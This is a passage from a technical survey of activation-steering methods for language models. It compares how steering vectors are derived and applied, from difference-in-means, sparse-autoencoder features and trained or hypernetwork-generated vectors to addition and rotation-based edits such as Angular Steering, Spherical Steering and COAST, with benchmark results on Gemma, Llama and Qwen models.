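For the emoji target, the first row corresponds to a prompt that asks for emojis and contains no answer yet, and the last row to an answer full of emojis. The answers give the weakest vectors, even though they display the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies at the "execution boundary", where the model is about to produce the behaviour, and that text in which the behaviour has already appeared matters less. The order in Qwen differs from the average, with the mean over instruction, question and answer doing slightly better than the last prompt token (0.527 against 0.506). The grid does not include the mean over only the response tokens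 with the prompt still in context, a common choice that Hundia and colleagues used for some of their vectors.

If the boundary explanation is right, answer-based vectors should work only to the extent that they contain the same signal. For many styles they would contain it, because a model halfway through an emoji-filled answer is about to write more emojis. To avoid this overlap, Ye and colleagues tested 16 relations, such as giving the opposite of a word, where the task is finished once the model has answered "big" with "small". In all three models, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over the completed exchange.

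They also projected the boundary direction out of the answer-based vectors. For the vector averaged over instruction, question and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. The boundary direction therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

Activations at the boundary contain plenty that has nothing to do with the target. Take a prompt with an instruction to mention dogs, some worked examples, a final question about stress, and the opening of an answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last activation reflects the expected word "dog", but also the question and the half-finished sentence. The researchers therefore ran the model on the final question and answer opening alone, without the instruction and examples, and subtracted that activation. They call this tail subtraction.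 With mean vectors, it achieved the following success rates:

| Model | Positive examples only | Minus negative examples | Minus matched tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best setting on the grid. When the researchers chose layers and strengths using separate validation questions, reading the last prompt token still beat averaging over answers. They also note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about source texts.

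### When no single direction fits

Steering is unreliable for some behaviours even when the tokens are well chosen. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training and 500 test questions for each. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the behaviour. The average shift was positive, but steering moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

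Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs agreed in direction, which the researchers measured by the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final vector v. If a behaviour had only two pairs, with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean would be (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Adding this mean would supply the small component the pairs share but not the larger one on which they differ. If the differences were instead (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean would be (3, 0) and each cosine 0.95, so one vector would represent both differences quite well.

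Collecting more examples improves a steering vector only up to a point. Vectors from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, but vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. The averages had therefore largely settled at 250 examples, yet steering was still unreliable for some behaviours. Braun attributes this to the form of the intervention, concluding that a single fixed vector is too simple to approximate how the model represents these behaviours.

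Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and an answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour but from different formats had cosines as low as 0.07, yet no format clearly outperformed the others. Ye and colleagues found large differences between sources, but they scored free text and discarded unreadable responses, while Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues scored the preference between two given answers at a fixed layer and strength. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a vector that shifts a binary preference may not be good enough to shape a whole answer.

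The study covers one model and multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not hold in other settings. Calculating the cosines takes almost no effort once the activations are saved. Low agreement is a good reason to split the behaviour into narrower ones, or to try another kind of intervention, before running a sweep over layers and strengths.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made stock of directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

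ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and dⱼ is a fixed vector that belongs to feature j. To steer with feature j, researchers add a multiple of dⱼ. The autoencoder learns without labels, so someone who wants to steer towards a behaviour has to find the right feature among tens of thousands.

One way to choose a feature is to search for a description that fits. Another language model writes a description of each feature, such as "terms related to apple trees", after reading the passages that activate it. The user can instead run labelled examples through the encoder and pick the feature that separates them best. SteerScope includes both methods and measures separation by AUROC, the probability that a feature is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one.

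Choosing features by separation gave no improvement over choosing them by label. On Gemma-2-9B, the feature chosen by its label raised the overall score by 0.079, and the one with the highest AUROC raised it by 0.068. On Gemma-2-2B the gains were 0.074 and 0.059. Difference in means gave much larger gains, of 0.35 and 0.22. The test favours choosing by label, because the target concepts came from a list of feature labels for the same autoencoders. A user's own concept might not match any label well.

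Like any other direction, a feature can reliably detect a concept but do little to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores these two roles separately. Both scores use the tokens that a feature promotes, found by passing dⱼ directly through the model's output matrix. The input score is high if these tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. In Gemma-2 models, features with high output scores steered far better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the target concept.

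This explains why labels and AUROC are both unreliable guides. A label usually summarises the texts that activate a feature, and AUROC measures how well the feature's activation separates texts, so both describe the feature's inputs. Computing the output score requires running the steered model, but only to see which tokens become more likely, which is much less work than judging complete answers.

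Relying on one feature can also miss part of a concept, because a large dictionary may split the concept among several features, each covering some of its uses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal. Features whose directions are close to a probe's direction tend to steer comparably well, which suggests that adding these neighbours can recover parts of a split concept.

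Wang and Koehn (2026), however, improved Gemma-3-12B-it's answers to questions in languages other than English with statistically selected features in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*. They ran 500 sentences, each in several languages, through the encoder and averaged every feature's activation per language. The translations have the same meaning, so differences between the averages should mostly reflect language. For each target language, they kept the three features whose average activation differed most from the average across the other languages, decoded those differences into a vector, and added it at the last prompt token in the final layer.

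Accuracy on XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, rose from 54.5% to 65.8% across nine languages. The unsteered model was close to guessing on this test, so it had a lot of room to improve. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.8%, although German got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 58.8% to 62.2% on XCOPA. Language may suit this selection rule unusually well, because the features that mark a text as Italian could also help the model continue in Italian.

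Vectors from other methods can elicit a concept, but they seldom align with the SAE feature labelled for it. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, covering four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance. Shukla takes this as evidence against the view that steering vectors encode the concepts they elicit. It could also mean that the labels are poor or that the concepts are split across several features.

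### Training the vector against the model's outputs

The methods described so far choose v without checking what the model writes. Another approach is to freeze the model and adjust v by gradient descent until steering makes the desired answers likely. This requires example answers that display the behaviour, which researchers usually get from another language model.

The simplest version, which AxBench calls SSV (supervised steering vector), uses the ordinary language-modelling loss. For an instruction x and an answer y that contains the concept,

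L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + v).

The loss is low when the steered model assigns a high probability to each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. Unlike the single-sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues, an SSV vector is trained on many answers to different instructions, so it should capture what those answers have in common.

ReFT-r1, also from AxBench, makes the same vector detect the concept and produce it. It assigns each token a detection score

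aₜ = ReLU(v·hₜ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training it adds m·v to the activations, where m is the mean of the k highest scores in the text. The loss is

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + m·v) + λ Σ aₜ,

with the second sum running over the tokens outside the top k. That term pushes their scores towards zero, so the detector stays silent except where the concept is clearest. Yang and colleagues set k to 8 and λ to 0.005.

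Unlike either of these losses, preference training includes an example of what to avoid. It compares two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without it (y⁰). BiPO, an earlier method, trains the vector to raise the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁰, compared with the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that the comparison with the unsteered model limits the vector. It rewards staying close to that model, even when the desired answer is extremely unlikely without steering, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

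Their method, reference-free preference steering or RePS, scores the two answers under the steered model only:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; steered) − (1/|y⁰|) log p(y⁰ | x; steered).

Dividing by the lengths |y⁺| and |y⁰| keeps long answers from dominating. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y⁰ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x), both computed with the unsteered model. If that model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −40 and the concept answer −100, β⁺ is 60, so raising the concept answer's average log-probability counts 60 times as much as lowering the ordinary answer's by the same amount.

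RePS trains the same vector for suppression too. It removes any positive component of h along v and requires the ordinary answer to win:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y⁰|) log p(y⁰ | x; removed) − (1/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; removed),

where β⁻ is defined like β⁺ with the answers exchanged. The full loss is

L(v) = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻),

where σ is the sigmoid function. It falls as both preferences grow. At each training step, RePS also draws a steering strength at random from a fixed set, so that v works over a range of strengths. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats the strength as another trainable quantity and learns it jointly with the vector.

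Wu, Yu and colleagues trained on 72 pairs of answers per concept, in Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Training with RePS produced better steering than training with the language-modelling loss or BiPO at every size. For suppression, RePS matched the language-modelling loss on Gemma-2 and beat it on the larger Gemma-3 models.

SteerScope's results, with every vector added at layer 20, show how much the loss can matter:

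| Training loss | Gain in overall score, Gemma-2-2B | Gain in overall score, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (SSV) | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Language modelling and detection (ReFT-r1) | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference (RePS) | 0.63 | 0.88 |

RePS differs from SSV and ReFT-r1 in more than its loss. It was trained for 18 passes over the data, whereas they were trained for three, and its use of random steering strengths during training may account for some of its lead. However, RePS still did better when Wu, Yu and colleagues compared it with a language-modelling loss that also used random strengths. The SSV result for the 9B model suggests that training alone guarantees little, since plain difference in means gained 0.35 on that model.

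### Generating the vector from a description

Training a new vector for every behaviour becomes tedious when there are thousands of behaviours. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network, to generate the vectors. The hypernetwork takes a steering prompt, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and, in some versions, information about the user's prompt, such as "Explain how to sort lists of numbers". It outputs a single vector, which the researchers add to the residual stream of the model they want to steer.

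The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with its later layers removed. It processes the steering prompt like any other text, and a small feed-forward network turns the last token's final activation into v. Sun and colleagues built three versions:

- The no-context version uses only the steering prompt, so each concept gets one fixed vector.
- The in-context version also reads the user's prompt as text, appended to the steering prompt.
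- The cross-attention version reads the steered model's own activations. At every layer of the hypernetwork, attention heads take their queries from the steering prompt and their keys and values from the steered model's residual stream at the layer to be edited.

Training uses the same language-modelling loss as SSV. The gradient passes through the frozen model and the added vector to update the hypernetwork's weights. The training data contain about 16,000 steering prompts, each with 72 user prompts. The researchers then measured overall scores on 500 training concepts with new user prompts, and on 500 concepts not used in training.

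| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, trained per concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The cross-attention version did better on unseen concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts with their own trained vectors. It roughly matched prompting on seen concepts but did worse than prompting on unseen ones. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which replaces the single vector with a learned multi-step path, reports higher scores on unseen concepts (1.015 for the 2B model and 1.113 for the 9B model).

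Much of HyperSteer's advantage comes from adapting v to the user's prompt, which ReFT-r1 doesn't do. The no-context version of HyperSteer is a fairer comparison because it also uses one direction per concept. In the 2B model, it matched ReFT-r1 on seen concepts but scored well below it on unseen ones. In the 9B model, it scored 0.633 on unseen concepts, about the same as ReFT-r1's 0.630, so in that model a description of the concept worked as well as a set of training examples.

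Performance on unseen concepts depends on the number of concepts in training. Each tenfold increase in steering prompts raised the score on unseen concepts by a roughly constant amount. After one pass over the data, a cross-attention hypernetwork for the 2B model scored 0.623 on a small set of unseen concepts when it started from a pretrained model and 0.582 when it started from random weights. Reducing the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score by 0.07 on unseen concepts and 0.03 on seen ones.

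The unseen concepts came from the same list of SAE feature labels as the training concepts, so they are similar in kind. It is unclear how well HyperSteer would handle a description of honesty or a subtle character trait. HyperSteer also has far more parameters to train than a single vector, and a hypernetwork built for one model doesn't work with another.

### How much data each source needs

SteerScope measures sample efficiency by rebuilding each vector from 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled examples per concept. It then divides the gain in overall score by the gain from all 144 examples. On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer and difference in means kept a relatively large share of their gain with a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

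Yang and colleagues also report gains from 24 examples, averaged over five random samples. The following table compares them with the gains from the full data for Gemma-2-9B.

| Source of v | Needed for a new behaviour | Gain, 24 examples | Gain, 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Positive and negative texts | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Probe weights | Positive and negative texts | 0.14 | 0.21 |
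| SAE feature chosen by label | A trained autoencoder and a fitting label | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SSV | Example answers | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| ReFT-r1 | Answers with and without the concept | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| RePS | Paired answers to the same instructions | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| HyperSteer | A description, once trained | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The two columns come from different sets of concepts and different sampling settings, so the ratios between them are only approximate. With 24 examples, ReFT-r1 was barely ahead of difference in means, which requires no training, but RePS was well ahead of both. A small dataset alone is therefore not a reason to avoid training.

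HyperSteer's figure of 24 examples per concept comes from training on all concepts together. With 50 concepts, that is 1,200 examples, and what the hypernetwork learns from one concept can help with another. Someone with 24 examples of a single behaviour and no trained hypernetwork could not expect the same result.

Using fewer examples reduced the gains more on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The gain from difference in means fell from 0.22 with the full data to 0.03 with 24 examples, and HyperSteer's gain fell from 0.58 to 0.25. Part of these drops comes from the change of set-up, since the SAE feature uses no examples and its gain also differed between the two runs (0.07 and 0.03). The change of set-up does not explain most of the drop for difference in means, which fits the finding by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary widely from one sample to the next.

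## Adding, removing, setting and rotating along a direction

A steering method needs a direction v and an operation that uses v to change the model's activations. Contrastive activation addition adds the same multiple of v to every activation. A method can instead remove an activation's component along v, set that component to a chosen value, or rotate the activation towards v without changing its length. All four operations can use the same v, but in the last three the change depends on the original activation.

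### Five operations on two activations

If a direction v has length one, the coordinate of an activation h along v is h·v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the coordinate is 3. The norm (length) of h is 5, so the cosine between h and v is 3/5 = 0.6. A second activation, (−1, 4), has coordinate −1, so it points slightly away from v, and its norm is about 4.1.

In the formulas below, α is the amount added, c is a chosen coordinate, and γ is a chosen cosine with v. The unit vector u points along the part of h perpendicular to v, and here it is (0, 1).

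| Operation | New activation | From (3, 4) | From (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 2 | h + αv | (5, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Addition, then restoring the norm | ‖h‖(h + αv)/‖h + αv‖ | (3.9, 3.1) | (1, 4) |
| Removal | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Setting, c = 5 | h + (c − h·v)v | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Rotation, γ = 0.8 | ‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²)u) | (4, 3) | (3.3, 2.5) |

Addition raises the norm of (3, 4) from 5 to 6.4 but leaves the norm of (−1, 4) unchanged. The reason is the middle term in

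‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²,

which is negative when h points away from v. Adding 1 instead of 2 would even shorten the second activation.

Addition moves both activations by the same amount, so their coordinates along v stay 4 apart. Setting moves them to the same coordinate, so an activation that lacks the feature moves a long way and one already at 5 doesn't move. This avoids overshooting, but it also erases any useful differences between tokens along v. Rotation gives both activations the same cosine with v, but their coordinates still differ (4 and 3.3) because the first activation is longer.

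### Removing sentiment

Suppose v is the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative film reviews, and the two activations come from a positive review (3, 4) and a negative one (−1, 4). Removing the component along v turns both into (0, 4), so the later layers no longer receive any difference between them along v.

Removal is the special case of setting with c = 0, and it gives a neutral result only if the two groups lie symmetrically around zero. If the typical coordinates for the two kinds of review are 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, so removal leaves both activations slightly on the negative side. Setting the coordinate to 1 would be a better way to make them neutral.

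Sentiment may also be encoded along other directions, as truth was in the attention head that Li and colleagues examined. Some methods remove the feature only when the component along the direction has a particular sign. When suppressing a concept, for example, RePS would change (3, 4) but not (−1, 4).

### What the next layer can see

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that adding or removing a direction and then restoring the norm amounts to a rotation. The angle between h and v has tangent ‖h⊥‖/(h·v), where h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to v. Adding αv changes the denominator to h·v + α. With α = 2, the activation (3, 4), where the first coordinate is the component along v, turns from 53° to 39°, while (−1, 4) turns from 104° to 76°, about twice as far. A very large α brings the angle close to 0° but never past it, and removal always brings it to 90°.

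The case for describing edits by angle rests on how current models normalize the residual stream. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models apply RMSNorm before each attention or feed-forward block, dividing the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. Doubling an activation's length without changing its direction therefore leaves the next block's input unchanged.

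This argument supports controlling direction, but it also weakens a common objection to addition. If normalisation hides the length of h from the next block, a change in length can't disturb that block directly. Length can matter only because each block's output is added back into the unnormalised stream, where the same output turns a longer activation less. Suppose the stream holds (4, 3) and a block adds (0, 2). The result, (4, 5), has a cosine of 0.62 with v. If the stream held (8, 6), adding the same (0, 2) would give (8, 8), which has a cosine of 0.71.

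### Angular Steering: rotation in a fixed plane

Angular Steering lets the user choose the rotation angle directly. Vu and Nguyen rotate activations in the same plane for every token and layer. They compute a difference-in-means direction before each attention and feed-forward block, and use these directions to define the plane. The first axis, b₁, is the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. The second, b₂, is the first principal component of all the directions, after subtracting its part along b₁. The plane therefore contains the main axis along which the direction varies from layer to layer.

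If h_P is the part of h that lies in the plane, the edit is

h ← h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

Rotating the activation h within a plane preserves its norm, the length of its projection onto the plane and its component outside the plane. It doesn't minimise any measure of damage. The plane is a heuristic choice, meant to contain the target feature and little else.

The method leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged, which limits how far it can steer. For example, splitting the second coordinate of (3, 4) over two dimensions gives h = (3, 2.4, 3.2), which still has norm 5. The part of h in the plane of the first two coordinates has length 3.84, so rotating only in that plane can raise the cosine with v to at most 3.84/5 = 0.77, short of a target of 0.8.

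Vu and Nguyen tested the method on emotions. They steered answers to ordinary instructions in steps of 10° and scored them with a model trained to recognise emotion. The happiness score was low at 0°, rose gradually until 140°, stayed high until 180°, and fell between 290° and 310°. When the model was asked how it was feeling, its answer described numbness at 0°, was a contented description of sunlight at 100°, and was full of joy at 230°. The shift between anger and calmness was also gradual. A user can therefore pick intermediate settings from a bounded range, which is easier than searching for an additive strength with no natural upper limit.

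In a separate comparison on a safety-related behaviour, carefully tuned addition changed the behaviour about as much as rotation did in all six models. The stronger evidence for the method comes from Vu and Nguyen's comparison of their fixed plane with the plane that contains h and v. The latter plane differs from token to token, and addition moves an activation within it. They measured the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder for a model to predict.

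| Model | Unsteered | Highest at any angle, fixed plane | Highest at any angle, plane of h and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

These maxima come from a sweep of the full circle, which includes rotations much larger than a moderate addition would produce. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Still, the fixed plane clearly tolerates a wider range of angles.

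Rotation in either plane keeps the norm constant, so the norm can't explain the difference between the planes. Even with a constant norm, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles in the fixed plane when the researchers rotated every activation. Rotating only activations with a positive component along b₁ made the output more stable.

### Spherical Steering: rotation towards the direction itself

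You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, return to the plane of h and v but turn the activation only part of the way. If φ is the angle between h and v, the edit is

h ← [sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ] h + ‖h‖ [sin(tφ)/sin φ] v,

where t is the share of the angle to cover. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points exactly along v. For h = (3, 4), φ is 53°, and t = 0.31 gives (4, 3). This formula, spherical linear interpolation or Slerp, comes from computer graphics. It follows the shortest path on a sphere, so it reaches a given cosine with the smallest possible turn. It keeps the norm fixed and shrinks everything perpendicular to v by the same factor.

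You et al. derive v from the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average norms of these two groups of activations differed by less than 1% at every layer, which suggests that the norm carries little information about truth. A gate sets the amount of rotation, t, for each token, with larger rotations for activations that lean away from truth and none for those that lean towards it.

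On TruthfulQA, the method made models better both at choosing between given answers and at writing their own. The score for written answers is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, the same measure Li and colleagues used.

| Method | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, generation | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Inference-time intervention | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
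| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama, accuracy also rose from 83% to 95% on COPA and from 75% to 89% on StoryCloze, a test of choosing a story's ending. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the full method also includes the gate. To compare the operations alone, You and colleagues removed the gate and varied the strength of both rotation and addition. They compared the two at equal reductions in effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the activations spread across. When effective rank fell by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) also reports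 that a rotation outperformed a matched additive update in a method for safety steering.

Strong rotation can still make answers uninformative. The researchers raised the scale of the rotation, which also caps t, in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Generation quality rose from 36.2 to 54.3 at a scale of 0.5, but fell to 11.4 at a scale of 1, because 97% of the answers were truthful but only 12% were informative. But accuracy on one of the multiple-choice measures rose from 27% to 46%, so anyone choosing the scale by that measure alone would have favoured the setting that made the model nearly useless at answering questions.

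This collapse is unsurprising given the formula, because a full rotation turns (3, 4) into (5, 0). That keeps the norm at 5 but removes everything in the activation that was not along v.

### COAST: choosing where to land

Rotation shrinks all the other components in equal proportion. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that some of these components matter more than others. Their method, COAST, fixes the norm and the cosine with v, and then picks the new activation x that minimises

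(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Its estimate at each site is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text, after scaling each activation h to length one. The penalty is therefore larger along directions in which activations on ordinary text tend to have large components.

In the earlier example, h = (3, 2.4, 3.2) has norm 5 and the target cosine is 0.8. Rotation in the plane of h and v gives (4, 1.8, 2.4), but (4, 2.4, 1.8) has the same norm and cosine. Suppose squared changes to the second coordinate are weighted ten times as heavily as those to the third. The first coordinate changes equally in both cases, so we can leave it out. The weighted sum of squared changes is then 10 × 0.6² + 0.8² = 4.24 for rotation and 1.4² = 1.96 for the alternative, which leaves the second coordinate unchanged. COAST searches all activations with the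 required norm and cosine for the one with the smallest weighted sum. If all directions have equal weight, this is the activation that ordinary rotation reaches.

COAST searches for the best point by gradient descent, starting from the rotated activation. An idealised version with infinitely small steps is proven to reach that point. The experiments use a single step, which made generation only 0.9 to 4.0% slower than without steering.

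The gain over ordinary rotation was also small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on six benchmarks of about 100 questions each and averaged the results over a range of steering angles.

| Model | Accuracy with rotation | Accuracy with COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 71.41 | 71.39 |
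| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.88 | 72.17 |

COAST changed the targeted safety-related behaviour slightly more effectively than ordinary rotation in three models and slightly less effectively in the fourth, with differences of at most 2.1 points. For the same effect on behaviour, its accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of addition. Most of this advantage over addition probably doesn't come from Σ, since ordinary rotation performed almost the same as COAST.

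The experiments may understate the benefit of carefully choosing where an activation ends up along v. For each token, the researchers multiplied the target cosine by the absolute value of the activation's existing cosine with v, so an activation with a cosine of 0.2 could only end up between −0.2 and 0.2. This tested weakening and reversing a feature, but the choice might matter more when a method pushes a feature well beyond its usual level.

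Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues also found that their damage measure had a strong negative correlation with accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (r below −0.9 on all six benchmarks). This only weakly supports the particular choice of Σ, because the points include different steering strengths, and stronger steering would tend to raise almost any measure of change while lowering accuracy.

### Separating angle from norm

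Testing whether rotation works because it preserves the norm requires changing the angle and the norm independently. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) did this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets covered truthfulness, toxicity and two kinds of sentiment data. They took v from the difference in means and edited every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model.

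They first trained classifiers on the full activation, on the activation scaled to length one, and on the norm alone. For sentiment in short film reviews, the accuracies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern, with accuracy from the norm alone never above 58%. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear classifier can use is in the direction.

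Activation norms vary much more in some models than in others. At the edited layer, the norm at the last prompt token typically varied by 6 to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but by 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. A rotation therefore has to preserve each activation's own norm instead of giving all activations the same norm.

The main comparison pits rotation against what the researchers call matched addition, which chooses a separate α for each token so that the result has cosine γ with v:

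α = γ‖h⊥‖/√(1 − γ²) − h·v.

For h = (3, 4) and γ = 0.8, α is 2.33 and matched addition gives (5.33, 4). This vector points in the same direction as the rotated activation (4, 3) but has norm 6.67 instead of 5. Matched addition leaves the perpendicular part at 4, while rotation shrinks it to 3. If an activation starts perpendicular to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its original size. Matched addition reaches the same cosine with that part unchanged, but lengthens the activation by 40%.

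The two methods behaved alike at small angles, but at large angles rotation raised perplexity much more and reduced MMLU accuracy more. Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations to a fixed cosine and multiplied the norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. Here perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia passages, relative to the unsteered model. Task gain is the average improvement on the four concept datasets, in percentage points.

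| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, same norm | Perplexity ratio, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, same norm | Task gain, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

The paper's headline result is that a modest increase in norm cuts perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. That figure comes from the last row, where perplexity falls from 152 to 84 times its normal level and the model is useless either way. At a cosine of 0.3, increasing the norm made almost no difference, and the method already had most of its task gain. The row for 0.5 is the best evidence for using a larger norm, since it improved both measures, though a sixfold rise in perplexity is still severe.

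Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects how much information an activation can hold, so a large rotation at constant norm displaces other information. Normalisation complicates this explanation, because the next block receives the same proportions whatever the norm. The benefit of a larger norm therefore has to come from the residual stream, where later layers add their outputs. A larger norm may help by keeping the existing contents closer to their usual size relative to those additions.

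### Where this leaves norm-preserving methods

These results support specifying an edit by its angle or cosine, and suggest that keeping the norm fixed does little harm when the rotation is modest. They don't show that rotation works better than addition because it keeps the norm fixed. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same αv to every activation, restoring the norm made little difference to the concept or the perplexity. Their blog post, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle*, instead says that restoring the norm makes generation worse. Another method, which rotated every activation by the same angle at constant norm, had much higher perplexity at high strengths than addition with the norm restored.

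How the turn varies between tokens therefore seems to matter more than the norm alone. This could also explain why the norm mattered in only one of the two comparisons. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt often has a very large norm. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns this token, whereas setting a fixed target cosine turns it as far as any other token.

You and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over addition to preserving the norm, but it could likewise come from how the method distributes the rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test the full method. Their version has no gate, brings every token to the same cosine, and was applied at only one layer. A fair test would run the gated method with norm multipliers of 1 and 1.2 at the moderate strengths where its answers are still informative.

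Fixing an activation's norm and its angle to the steering direction still leaves most of the activation unspecified. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and shifted the perpendicular part away from where rotation had put it. A shift of 0.2 radians, about 11°, raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23% on average. Shifts along directions in which activations vary a lot did the most damage, which fits the premise of COAST, although this breakdown rests on very few cases. The unshifted result of rotation was best in almost every case, but the experiment didn't include the shifts that COAST would make.

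*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* also traces part of the problem to directions other than v. In its experiments on 100 concepts, results varied between inputs even when v was well aligned with the concept. The paper proposes that this happens because some positions in a plane perpendicular to v help activate the concept, while others suppress or delay it. Differences between examples can be used to identify the plane, but not the helpful positions within it. If this is right, some inputs would still respond poorly to an edit along v even with better control of the angle and norm.

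## Subspaces, learned maps and multi-step changes

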